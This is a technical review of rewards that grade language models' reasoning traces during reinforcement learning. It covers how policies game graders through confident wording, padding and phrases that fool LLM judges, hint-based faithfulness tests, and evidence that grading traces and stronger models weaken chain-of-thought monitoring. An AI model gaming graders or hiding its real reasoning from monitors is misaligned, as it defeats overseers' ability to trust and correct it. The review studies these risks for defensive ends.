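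The classifier labels each sentence of a trace by its role, such as evidence, claim or qualifier (a hedge). A formula then gives 70 percent of the weight to how well-formed the sentences are and 30 percent to the transitions between them. Going from evidence to a claim counts as a good transition, while going from a comment on the model's own progress to a qualifier counts as a bad one.

In the trace "The patient's albumin is low. The answer is C.", the answer is wrong. If the classifier labels the two sentences as evidence and claim, both count as well-formed and the only transition counts as good, so the trace still gets the full score of 1. Changing the second sentence to "The answer is probably C" would halve that sentence's score, because it would then combine a claim with a hedge. The policy can therefore raise its score by sounding certain.

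Kim and Yang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on several combinations of rewards:

| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| Structure | The traces collapsed |
| Structure and length | The traces were well-formed but irrelevant to the question |
| Structure, length and correct answers | Correctness largely prevented these problems |

The first result makes sense because the structure score is an average, so a policy gains nothing from writing more than a few good sentences. The length reward is 0.24 for 2 sentences, 0.89 for 30 and 0.95 for 60. A policy therefore gets most of it by reaching about 30 sentences, regardless of their content.

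In the third combination, a correct answer earned 2 points and the structure score added at most 1. Trained this way, the model solved 84.7 percent of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 77.9 percent when trained on correctness and length alone. A score that is easy to game can therefore still help if correct answers count for more.

### Text that sways the judge

Some text earns reward without resembling an argument. The 2025 paper *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* studied judges that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. It found that superficial text could make them accept a wrong answer, and that asking them to reason first didn't reliably help. Adding examples of such text to a judge's training data helped substantially.

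In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers. One small judge accepted "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" as an answer to 90 percent of the problems, although no theorems followed. Recent judges can have such flaws too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone opening brace as an answer to 85 percent of the problems, but it accepted hardly any of the other texts.

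These judges graded answers rather than reasoning traces. But a thinking reward model is often a similar language model, so a developer should test it with the same kinds of text.

Lyu and colleagues also tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy already writes a text by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per training step, 2 percent of them claim that its "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer, and the judge accepts this claim 61 percent of the time. That makes 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 rewarded responses per step. The line about theorems, which appears in 1 percent of responses and is accepted 90 percent of the time, gives only 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the claim about algorithms first, even though the line about theorems fools the judge more easily.

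The prediction was right in all 12 main training runs in which a policy exploited the judge, while the text that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. But in some later runs, a text with a higher acceptance rate took over, so a developer has to keep monitoring after the first exploit appears.

The policy almost never wrote these texts on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning data. In three control runs without them, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Thinking rewards may be easier to game in this respect, because reasoning models already often write phrases like "let me double-check". Training can reinforce such a phrase even if the grader overrates it only slightly.

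All the exploitation happened on hard questions, where an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepted was often one of the few rewarded responses in its group. If only correct answers can earn a thinking reward, gaming might start on easy questions instead, because the reward has the most influence when every answer in the group is correct.

Length can also mislead a judge. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers, which the policy then learns to write.

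### Longer reasoning under the Thinking Checklist Reward

During training, Qwen2.5-7B also produced longer responses with Liu and colleagues' checklist reward than without it. Its final answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 stayed about the same length, so the extra text was probably in the reasoning. This is unsurprising, since covering five checklist items usually takes more words than covering two.

The longer reasoning seems to have been useful. All five models that Liu and colleagues trained had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 than with the outcome reward alone, even after correcting for answer length. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also preferred their answers on a smaller set of questions.

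The ratio of checklist scores to answer ratings, which the surplus rule tracks, gradually fell during training. If the policy had mainly learned to game the checklist judge, this ratio should have risen. But the checklist bonus had a small weight, and a larger weight might have led to more gaming.

None of this shows that the answers depended on the extra reasoning. A researcher could test whether they did by deleting the passages about particular checklist items and having the model answer again from the shortened trace. If the answers stay just as good, the passages were useful only for earning reward. A second version of the test should replace the passages with irrelevant text of the same length, in case the model benefits just from having more tokens to compute with.

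Until someone runs this test, useful work seems more likely than pure gaming, though the traces may contain some of both.

### What to log and what to do about it

The total reward can look normal even after a model stops writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better, and rewarded only for its answer and format. Late in training, its responses became very long and the reward dropped. Then the length fell to 9 tokens and the reward recovered. The model had learned to predict without writing any reasoning, but a developer who logged only the reward could have mistaken this change for a brief disturbance.

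That run had no thinking reward, but the same kind of logging is useful with one:

| Sign | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The thinking reward rises while accuracy on held-out questions stalls | The policy exploits the grader | Return to an earlier checkpoint, give correct answers more weight, and retrain the grader on recent traces |
| Traces quickly get longer | Padding or needless checks | Train the grader on pairs in which the longer trace adds only filler |
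| Traces quickly get shorter | The policy skips reasoning that the grader doesn't miss | Train the grader on traces with missing steps, and reduce the weight on economy |
| A few phrases spread through most traces | The grader rewards the wording | Score the traces with and without the phrases, and add such pairs to the grader's training data |
| A second judge disagrees more and more with the grader | The policy exploits a quirk of the grader | Have people review the disagreements and correct the labels |

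A growing gap between the thinking reward and accuracy can be harmless. If only correct answers can earn the thinking reward, it is meant to improve the traces of answers that are already correct, so it should be able to rise while accuracy stays level. The developer can check for gaming by having people compare traces from early and late in training without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the late ones, the higher score is probably due to gaming.

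The developer can detect needless checks by counting how often a check leads to a correction. If the average trace goes from one check to four, but the policy still corrects a mistake in only 5 percent of traces, the extra checks are probably needless. The traces compared need to come from questions of similar difficulty, because a better policy makes fewer mistakes to correct.

The second judge should never contribute to the reward. Otherwise, the policy can learn to get high scores from both judges, and comparing them no longer reveals gaming. When there is an answer key, a hidden checker is even better. Lyu and colleagues used one to count the wrong answers that the judge accepted.

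Banning a suspicious phrase is a weak remedy. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking the first text that the policy exploited delayed the gaming by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another. A better remedy is to retrain the grader on many variations of the same trick, including some that the policy hasn't used yet.

All these signs can fail if the policy takes a shortcut but writes an ordinary trace. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) measures how much reasoning effort a model needs to earn its reward, instead of looking for an admission in the text. One simple version is to cut a trace off after a tenth of its length and ask for the answer. If the model already gives the right answer to a problem that should take many steps, it may have used a shortcut, and the rest of the trace may not have contributed to the answer.

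### Readable, valid and faithful reasoning

Graders and developers can mean three different things by good reasoning:

- Readable reasoning is easy to follow.
- Valid reasoning supports its conclusion.
- Faithful reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

The parallelogram problem, in which the right answer is 6, can illustrate the differences. The traces below are invented.

| Trace | Readable | Valid | Faithful |
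|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves 3y − 8 = 10, gets 6 and writes down this working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model guesses 6, then writes the same working to justify it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model guesses 6 and writes "I can't solve this, so I'll guess 6" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model solves the equation but changes language in the middle of sentences | No | Yes | Yes |

A grader that reads only text can't tell the first two traces apart. SophiaVL-R1's criteria measure readability (consistent language and no repetition) and validity (logical soundness), but not faithfulness.

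A thinking reward can lower the score of a trace that faithfully shows how the model reached its answer. SophiaVL-R1's grader gave 0.2 to a trace in which the model calculated 22.33 and then looked for a nearby whole number among the options. The argument deserved a low score, but the trace was useful to a human reader because it showed the guess. A policy can score higher by learning to solve the equation, or by continuing to guess and hiding the guess behind a clean derivation. The thinking reward alone doesn't favour solving the equation over hiding the guess.

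Faithfulness has more than one part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates why a model gave an answer from the steps it took to get there. A trace could show the calculation accurately but omit that the model chose this method because a user had hinted at the result. Monitoring can therefore fail even if the model needs its written reasoning.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

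Researchers can't directly observe why a model chose its answer, but they can influence the choice and check whether the trace reveals the influence. Guan, Wang and colleagues call this an intervention test in *Monitoring Monitorability*, where they also propose tests of whether the trace reveals the steps taken or some property of the final output. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses their tests, including one in which difficult science questions come with hints about the answer. A separate model, the monitor, reads the trace without seeing the final answer and tries to identify the influence.

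For the parallelogram, a simple version would work like this:

1. Ask the question 100 times and count how often the model chooses the wrong option 10.
2. Add "A teacher thinks the answer is 10" and ask another 100 times.
3. Have a monitor read the traces and count how many reveal that the hint affected the choice.

Suppose the model gives the answer 10 in 10 responses without the hint and in 70 with it. The hint accounts for about 60 of those 70. If 15 traces reveal its influence, about a quarter of the influenced traces are faithful in this respect. In the others, the model might claim to read the opposite side as 22, solve 3y − 8 = 22 and get 10, without mentioning the teacher.

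The first step matters because some responses would have given 10 anyway, so their traces have no influence to report. The test also covers only one kind of influence, so a model that mentions hints might still leave out that it guessed.

To measure how a thinking reward affects faithfulness, a researcher would run the test on the policy before training, after training with only an outcome reward, and after training with both rewards. The outcome-only run is necessary because reinforcement learning may change faithfulness even if nobody grades the trace.

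No study seems to have measured faithfulness before and after training with a whole-trace grader. The closest is *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), which compares the quality and causal importance of traces across different kinds of training, though its experiments don't show what a thinking reward model would do. Fine-tuning on examples made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common, but the settings with additional rewards didn't preserve the variety of language in the traces.

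### Whether to train on the trace at all

Many AI safety researchers advise developers not to train directly on the reasoning trace. A monitor that reads the trace may discover a harmful plan before the model acts on it. If training penalizes traces that reveal harmful plans, the model may still make such plans but stop writing them down.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring reasoning traces is imperfect but promising, and warn that the ability to do so may be fragile. They call for protecting this ability and ask the developers of the most advanced models to consider how their decisions affect it.

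*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. One is accidentally including the trace in what a grader sees, which a thinking reward does on purpose.

Supporters of thinking rewards can reply that an ungraded trace may still be uninformative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's ungraded traces were hard to read, and the model that predicted research success stopped writing its reasoning altogether. A thinking reward can at least help train the policy to keep writing its reasoning in clear language. Readers can find mistakes more easily in an orderly trace, provided the trace is faithful.

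The disagreement depends largely on whether the model needs its written reasoning. If it can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, better steps should usually lead to better answers, and it can't freely replace them with filler. If it doesn't need to write anything to solve the problem, a thinking reward can change the text without changing the underlying computation. The same reward could therefore be fairly safe for a small model on hard problems but not for a much stronger model.

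The choice of criteria also matters. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) improved monitoring by rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or any labels. The method helped with three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces nobody had deliberately degraded.

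This is evidence against a blanket rule, but it doesn't support rewards for reasoning quality. The trace "The teacher says 10, so I'll choose 10" is informative about the answer and would score well under Bakker and Anwar's reward, but it should score low under the usual criteria for sound reasoning. An informative trace also isn't necessarily faithful, because it can make the answer easy to predict without giving the real reason for it.

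A compromise is to leave the trace ungraded and grade a separate explanation written by the model, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 grades finished proofs. This reduces the direct pressure on the trace but may not remove it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that traces can also become less informative just because the same model writes both the trace and the graded output.

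### The state of monitoring in December 2026

Recent models depend less on their written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, using two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without a trace, and how well it can change its trace on request.

They found that better text prediction in pretraining and some changes in model architecture improve models' ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control over the trace. They call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better pretraining makes models more capable without written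 reasoning.

Models' control over their reasoning traces has grown quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI still described their poor control as good news for monitoring. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, in Financial Express, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra changed its reasoning as instructed in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for traces of roughly 1,000 tokens.

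A model's ability to change its reasoning trace doesn't show that it intends to deceive anyone. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the tests used.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar overall conclusion to OpenAI's. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

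The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. On problems below its limit, a model can write its trace mainly to suit the grader and still get the answer right.

None of these studies tested a thinking reward model, so they don't show that such a reward would make matters worse. They do suggest that the risk is larger for frontier models than for the small policies in the SophiaVL-R1, ME² and checklist experiments. A developer who relies on traces to supervise an AI agent risks weakening that supervision by grading them, and should avoid doing so until tests before and after training show no loss of faithfulness. A thinking reward is easier to justify for a small mathematics model whose traces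 nobody uses for oversight, though its traces shouldn't then be treated as evidence of how the model found its answers.

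## Judging the trained model against simpler rewards

A thinking reward needs labelled traces and extra compute, and it may make traces less useful for oversight. These drawbacks are justified only if the policy gives better answers than one trained with a simpler reward. In a fair test, both policies start from the same base model and only the reward differs in training, but few published comparisons meet this standard.

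### SophiaVL-R1 against plain GRPO

SophiaVL-R1 is most usefully compared with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by plain GRPO with only the outcome reward. Fan and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | Plain GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | SophiaVL-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 67.5 | 69.9 | 66.8 | 71.3 |
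| MathVerse | 44.0 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 48.8 |
| MMMU | 58.7 | 58.0 | 59.1 | 61.3 |
| ChartQA | 86.3 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| MMBench | 83.3 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| MMStar | 64.3 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 66.7 |

SophiaVL-R1 beats plain GRPO on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. It also leads on MME, a seventh benchmark with its own scale (2,404 against 2,298). Plain GRPO improved the base model's average by only 0.9 points, so the thinking reward seems to have added more than the outcome reward.

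Some of these leads are small in absolute terms. The MathVista test has 1,000 questions, so a lead of 1.4 points is 14 questions. The most striking MathVista result is in logical reasoning, where accuracy rose from 24.3 to 35.1 percent, but that is a rise from 9 to 13 right answers out of 37.

SophiaVL-R1's grader also learned from scores by a 72-billion-parameter model, which the plain GRPO run did not use. Part of the gain might therefore come from using a stronger model's output in any form, rather than from the form of the reward. A baseline fine-tuned on the larger model's own solutions would test this. The same question applies to the ME² grader and the Thinking Checklist Reward, which rely on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o.

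Fan and colleagues also report that SophiaVL-R1 leads a model that uses a PRM called VisualPRM by 18.1 points on MathVerse. They suggest that their method may guide training better than PRMs do. The comparison provides almost no evidence about PRMs, because the two models started from different base models. The VisualPRM model belongs to the InternVL2.5 family and scored 30.7 percent. SophiaVL-R1's base model scored 44.0 before this training, which accounts for 13.3 of the 18.1 points. Plain GRPO accounts for another 1.3, leaving 3.5 for the thinking reward.

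The claim that the trained model beats LLaVA-OneVision-72B, a model ten times its size, has a similar weakness. The untrained base model already scored higher than the larger model on four of the six benchmarks for which both have scores.

### No grader, a step grader and a whole-trace grader

The ME² experiments are a cleaner test. Zhang and colleagues trained three policies from each of three base models, using the same questions and settings. The first policy got only the outcome reward. The second also got a score from ReasonFlux-PRM, and the third got one from the ME² grader instead, both through the same gated formula. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five science and general reasoning benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows the training time for one of the base models.

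| Base model | Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | With ReasonFlux-PRM | With ME² grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 10.4 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| | Mathematics | 14.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 20.3 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| | Mathematics | 34.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science and general | 22.2 | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
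| | Mathematics | 16.3 | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hours on four GPUs | – | 44 | 52 | 49 |

Training with the ME² grader raised average scores by 2.0 to 3.9 points over training with the outcome reward alone, and gave better results on 29 of the 30 individual comparisons (ten benchmarks for each of three base models). Compared with ReasonFlux-PRM, it raised the averages by 1.0 to 2.4 points and gave better results on 24 of the 30.

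Those 30 results aren't independent, because each base model had only one training run per reward. If the three rewards were equally good, the outcome reward would come last for all three base models by chance about 1 time in 27, and the ME² grader would beat ReasonFlux-PRM for all three about 1 time in 8. So the evidence that a grader helps is stronger than the evidence about which grader to use. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the scores of the 7-billion-parameter policies trained with the two graders differed by one question.

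Even if a win over ReasonFlux-PRM were certain, it wouldn't show that scoring whole traces is better than scoring steps. ReasonFlux-PRM scores both steps and whole traces, and it learned partly from correctness, unlike the ME² grader.

The ME² grader also had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues trained it on questions from WebInstruct-verified, which supplied the policies' questions too. They took ReasonFlux-PRM ready-made from another team. The shared formula may also favour one grader, because if ReasonFlux-PRM's scores vary less than the ME² grader's, they have less influence in groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

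The whole-trace grader added 11 percent to the training time, and ReasonFlux-PRM added 18 percent because it needs two passes through the network to compute its full reward. These figures exclude the work of building a grader, which for ME² took 20 hours of training and about $5,000 of labelling. A developer who plans only one run therefore spends more time and money building the grader than using it. All the policies trained for 300 steps, so the study doesn't show whether five more hours of outcome-only training would have worked as well.

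Zhang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3.2 compare the reasoning of the trained policies. It preferred the traces from policies trained with the ME² grader to those from all the others. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had also labelled the grader's training data, so this result shows that the policies learned to produce traces that match its preferences. The accuracy results are better evidence because they depend much less on those preferences.

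### Open-ended answers

Liu and colleagues trained five models with and without the Thinking Checklist Reward. Both versions used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate limits on how far an update may raise and lower a token's probability. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions' answers to 480 questions from three sets. The margin is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4.1 preferred the checklist version minus the percentage on which it preferred the other.

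| Model | Margin, average of three sets | Margin, all questions equal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +8.6 | +7.9 | 0.2 to 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +10.9 | +9.6 | 1.9 to 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +9.3 | +8.8 | 0.6 to 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.7 | +7.1 | −0.6 to 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | +7.8 | +6.3 | −1.5 to 14.6 |

The averages in the first column of margins, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, give Vicuna Eval's 80 questions as much weight as each of the two 200-question sets. Counting every question equally lowers all five margins a little. The intervals are for these lower margins, and two include zero. Still, all five models improved, and the gains are not trivial. DAPO alone beat the untrained models by 5.8 to 12.4 points on the first measure.

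The gains were smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0. The checklist reward raised the length-corrected win rate by 0.7 to 2.0 points for four of the models and by only 0.02 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists and GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so the policies may have learned to write answers that OpenAI's models prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the checklist version for all five models, so this is less likely to fully explain the results. But Gemini judged only the Vicuna questions, where GPT-4.1 had found the largest margins on average. The study did not have people compare the answers.

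### A reward based on steps

ProcessThinker (Wu et al., June 2026) makes the strongest recent case for scoring steps. Its reward is the average success rate of continuations from each step. The table gives percent accuracy on four video question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 62.9 | 65.6 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
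| Fine-tuning on tagged steps | 58.8 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Then outcome reward | 60.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Then both rewards | 61.7 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
| Then step reward only | 63.3 | 68.5 | 31.7 | 75.4 | 59.7 |

The last three policies share the same fine-tuned starting point, so they can be compared fairly directly. The step reward beat the outcome reward on every benchmark, by 2.2 points on average. This is about the same as the gain SophiaVL-R1 got from its thinking reward, although the tasks and base models differ.

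The method also avoids several weaknesses of learned graders. It needs no written criteria or labels for reasoning quality. A policy can't raise the reward by learning what a judge scores highly, because every continuation has to reach the answer in the answer key. For problems with clear answers, it is therefore a serious alternative to a thinking reward model.

The main problem with the comparison is that it doesn't control for compute. The outcome-only run sampled four responses per question, while the step reward could require up to 96 further continuations. A fair baseline would use the same amount of compute on larger groups or more questions. Wu and colleagues trained on only 1,250 questions in this stage, and they acknowledge that the compute needed for the continuations can cancel the benefit of needing less data.

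Using both rewards together added only 0.4 points, which is also puzzling. If the step reward helps so much, giving it part of the weight should probably have added more. Chance may explain some of the difference, or the outcome reward may have had a much larger effect on training than the step reward.

### A reward based on internal activity

In November 2026, Han and colleagues reported results for their attention process reward model. Despite its name, the model scores whole responses, so the results aren't evidence for scoring individual steps.

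The researchers added the scorer to three reinforcement learning methods, in five combinations of method and policy size, and tested the policies on four mathematics benchmarks. The chance that at least one of eight responses was right rose by 2.9 points on average. The average accuracy of a single response rose by only 0.8 points, which is the gain that matters to a user who asks a question once.

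Even the larger gain depends on few problems. In four of the five combinations, the policy solved two more of the 30 2025 AIME problems in at least one of eight attempts. Those two problems alone add 1.7 points to an average over four benchmarks.

The effect on length was inconsistent. The median response got 17 percent shorter in one combination and 22 percent longer in another. Han and colleagues describe an overall tendency towards shorter responses, but a developer who wants to reduce compute couldn't rely on that tendency.

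One of their baselines was FAPO, Ding and colleagues' method of penalising correct answers with flawed reasoning. It did worse than plain GRPO on both policies, with single-response accuracy of 31.2 percent against 33.4 for the smaller policy and 43.6 against 45.5 for the larger one. Ding and colleagues had found an improvement in their own tests, which suggests that such gains may depend on the setup. The result doesn't refute FAPO, because teams often tune other people's methods less carefully than their own.

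### Larger policies

Yang and colleagues used ImpRIF to train three policies to follow instructions with hidden conditions, including the largest policy in these studies, which has 32 billion parameters. They trained each policy with and without the thinking reward, and repeated the comparison with a bonus for answers that beat those of a stronger model. The table gives the average change in percentage points from adding the thinking reward, using one main measure from each of five outside benchmarks.

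| Policy | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 8 billion | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| 32 billion | +0.4 | +1.4 |

All six averages rose slightly. The 32-billion-parameter policy without the bonus gained 1.8 points on MedMT, a test of medical conversations, but lost 1.4 on MultiChallenge, a difficult test of long conversations.

On ImpRIF's own test set, the thinking reward alone barely changed the share of instructions followed completely. It stayed at 48.2 percent for the smallest policy and 55.1 percent for the largest, and rose from 51.2 to 51.8 percent for the middle one. The share of individual conditions the middle policy satisfied fell from 78.9 to 74.9 percent. Yang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the thinking reward helped consistently and especially on this test set. Their other explanation, that the policies had already learned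 most of what they could from this type of instruction during fine-tuning, is more plausible.

This is close to a null result, even though the judge could compare each trace with a reference chain of reasoning. It also suggests that a thinking reward adds less when fine-tuning has already trained the policy to reason about the task.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Fan and colleagues argue that sound reasoning generalises better than reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If so, a thinking reward should help on tasks unlike the training questions.

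SophiaVL-R1 provides only a partial test because its training data already included general questions about images as well as reasoning problems, so benchmarks such as MMStar aren't clearly outside it. The best evidence comes from MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. Plain GRPO lowered the base model's accuracy there by 0.7 points, while training with the thinking reward raised it by 2.6 points.

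Zhang and colleagues trained on science and mathematics questions. The benchmark least like these is probably BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult general reasoning tasks. The ME² grader's gains over the outcome reward alone were only 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2 points there for the three base models. The gains were larger on FrontierScience, at 2.2, 7.3 and 3.9 points. FrontierScience shares a subject with the training data, but its questions are of a different type, because a program can't check their answers with simple rules.

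One of the three question sets used to test the Thinking Checklist Reward comes from the same source as the training data. The average margin over the five models was 7.2 points on that set, 6.8 on Dolly Eval and 12.5 on Vicuna Eval. So the gains carried over to questions from other sources, though all three sets contain ordinary chatbot requests.

ImpRIF reports small gains on outside benchmarks and almost none on its own test. This odd pattern could mean that the thinking reward taught general habits, or that the small gains are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues also report improvements on logic and mathematics benchmarks, but they compare the fully trained models with the base models, so the improvements could come from fine-tuning or the other rewards.

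Han and colleagues also trained a new scorer for code and used 3,000 programming problems to train the policy. The accuracy of a single response on LiveCodeBench rose from 14.0 to 16.1 percent. This shows that the method can work in another field, but it doesn't show that a policy rewarded for good mathematics becomes better at programming.

None of these six studies trained an agent that uses tools. In a long agent task, the trace contains results from outside the model, and a good plan can fail because a website is down. A grader that works on algebra may therefore not work on agent traces.

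### How much could be chance

Most of the reported gains over an outcome reward are between 1 and 4 points, and none of the six studies gives error bars for repeated training runs. Two runs with identical settings can differ because the policy samples different responses and so learns from different examples. In the tests of Trust-GRPO, versions that should have behaved almost alike ended up more than a point apart, which suggests how large such differences may be.

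Averaging 32 responses to each AIME problem, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the score of one trained policy more precise but doesn't show what a second training run would have produced. Their paper also lists two sets of scores for what appears to be the same policy, with 83.0 and 83.6 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A difference of that size between two rewards is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

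Han and colleagues tried five weights for their scorer, from 0.1 to 0.5. In order of increasing weight, the smaller policy solved 79.0, 77.4, 80.0, 76.8 and 78.4 percent of MATH500 problems at least once in eight attempts. Three of the five weights did worse than plain GRPO, which uses no scorer and reached 78.6 percent. A real effect of the weight would probably look smoother. The main results for this policy use the weight that gave 80.0 percent.

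Zhang and colleagues compared their three weights on the same ten benchmarks they used for the main results. Choosing settings on the test questions makes the best one look better than it is. Choosing the weight on a separate set of questions would avoid this.

A rough calculation shows how many runs a developer needs. If the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation s, and each reward gets n runs, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two rewards is about

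$$\pm 1.96\, s\, \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With s at 1 point, the margin is 2.8 points for one run per reward, 1.6 for three and 1.2 for five. Single runs can therefore detect a gain of 4 points, but not the 1.0 to 2.4 points between the ME² grader and ReasonFlux-PRM. (The true value of s is unknown, and averages over many benchmarks may vary less.)

Another limitation is that most of the base models are small and several are old. On the 2024 AIME, the ME² grader raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 16.8 to 19.1 percent. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B scored 44.7 percent with a single response and no extra training. A developer with an old base model would gain far more by replacing it than by adding a grader.

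The gains may differ for stronger models. A stronger policy gets every answer right in more groups, so the thinking reward determines more of the updates. This could increase both the benefit of a good grader and the harm from a poor one.

### An experiment that would isolate step scoring

No published comparison changes only whether the grader scores steps or the whole trace. A suitable experiment would train one policy with each of these rewards:

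| Reward for correct answers | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Whether any grader helps |
| One score for the whole trace | The thinking reward itself |
| Step scores averaged into one reward | Whether scoring steps gives a better total |
| Step scores with a separate advantage for each step | Whether it helps to credit individual steps |
| Whole-trace scores shuffled among the correct responses in a group | Whether the scores contain useful information |
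| A higher score for shorter traces | Whether the grader beats a simple rule |

The last two comparisons are easy to add, but none of the six studies included them. The shuffled scores have the same spread as the real ones but no connection to the reasoning, so a policy that improves just as much when trained on them hasn't benefited from the grader's judgement.

To keep everything else equal, the developer would need to:

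1. Take one set of correct traces from the policy's own outcome-only run, and use it for both graders.
2. Have the same judge score the steps and the whole traces under the same criteria, in separate calls with the same total number of tokens.
3. Train both graders from the same base model, and let the step grader read the complete trace before it scores any step. Otherwise, it would also differ in how much context it has.
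4. Rescale the scores so that both graders' rewards have the same spread within a group, then use one formula and one weight. The version with separate advantages needs the same total influence on the update.
5. Fix the rule for combining step scores in advance, and limit the number of steps that count, so that padding can't decide the result.
6. Choose the weight on separate questions, then test every policy once on the final benchmarks.

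The test should include both short solutions and long traces with many corrections, because Lee and colleagues found that step graders lose accuracy as traces get longer. If step scoring works better on short solutions and whole-trace scoring works better on long ones, an average over all problems could hide the difference.

Five runs for each of the six rewards would mean 30 runs. At about 200 GPU-hours per run, as in the ME² experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy would need about 6,000 GPU-hours, not counting the labelling or the training of the two graders.
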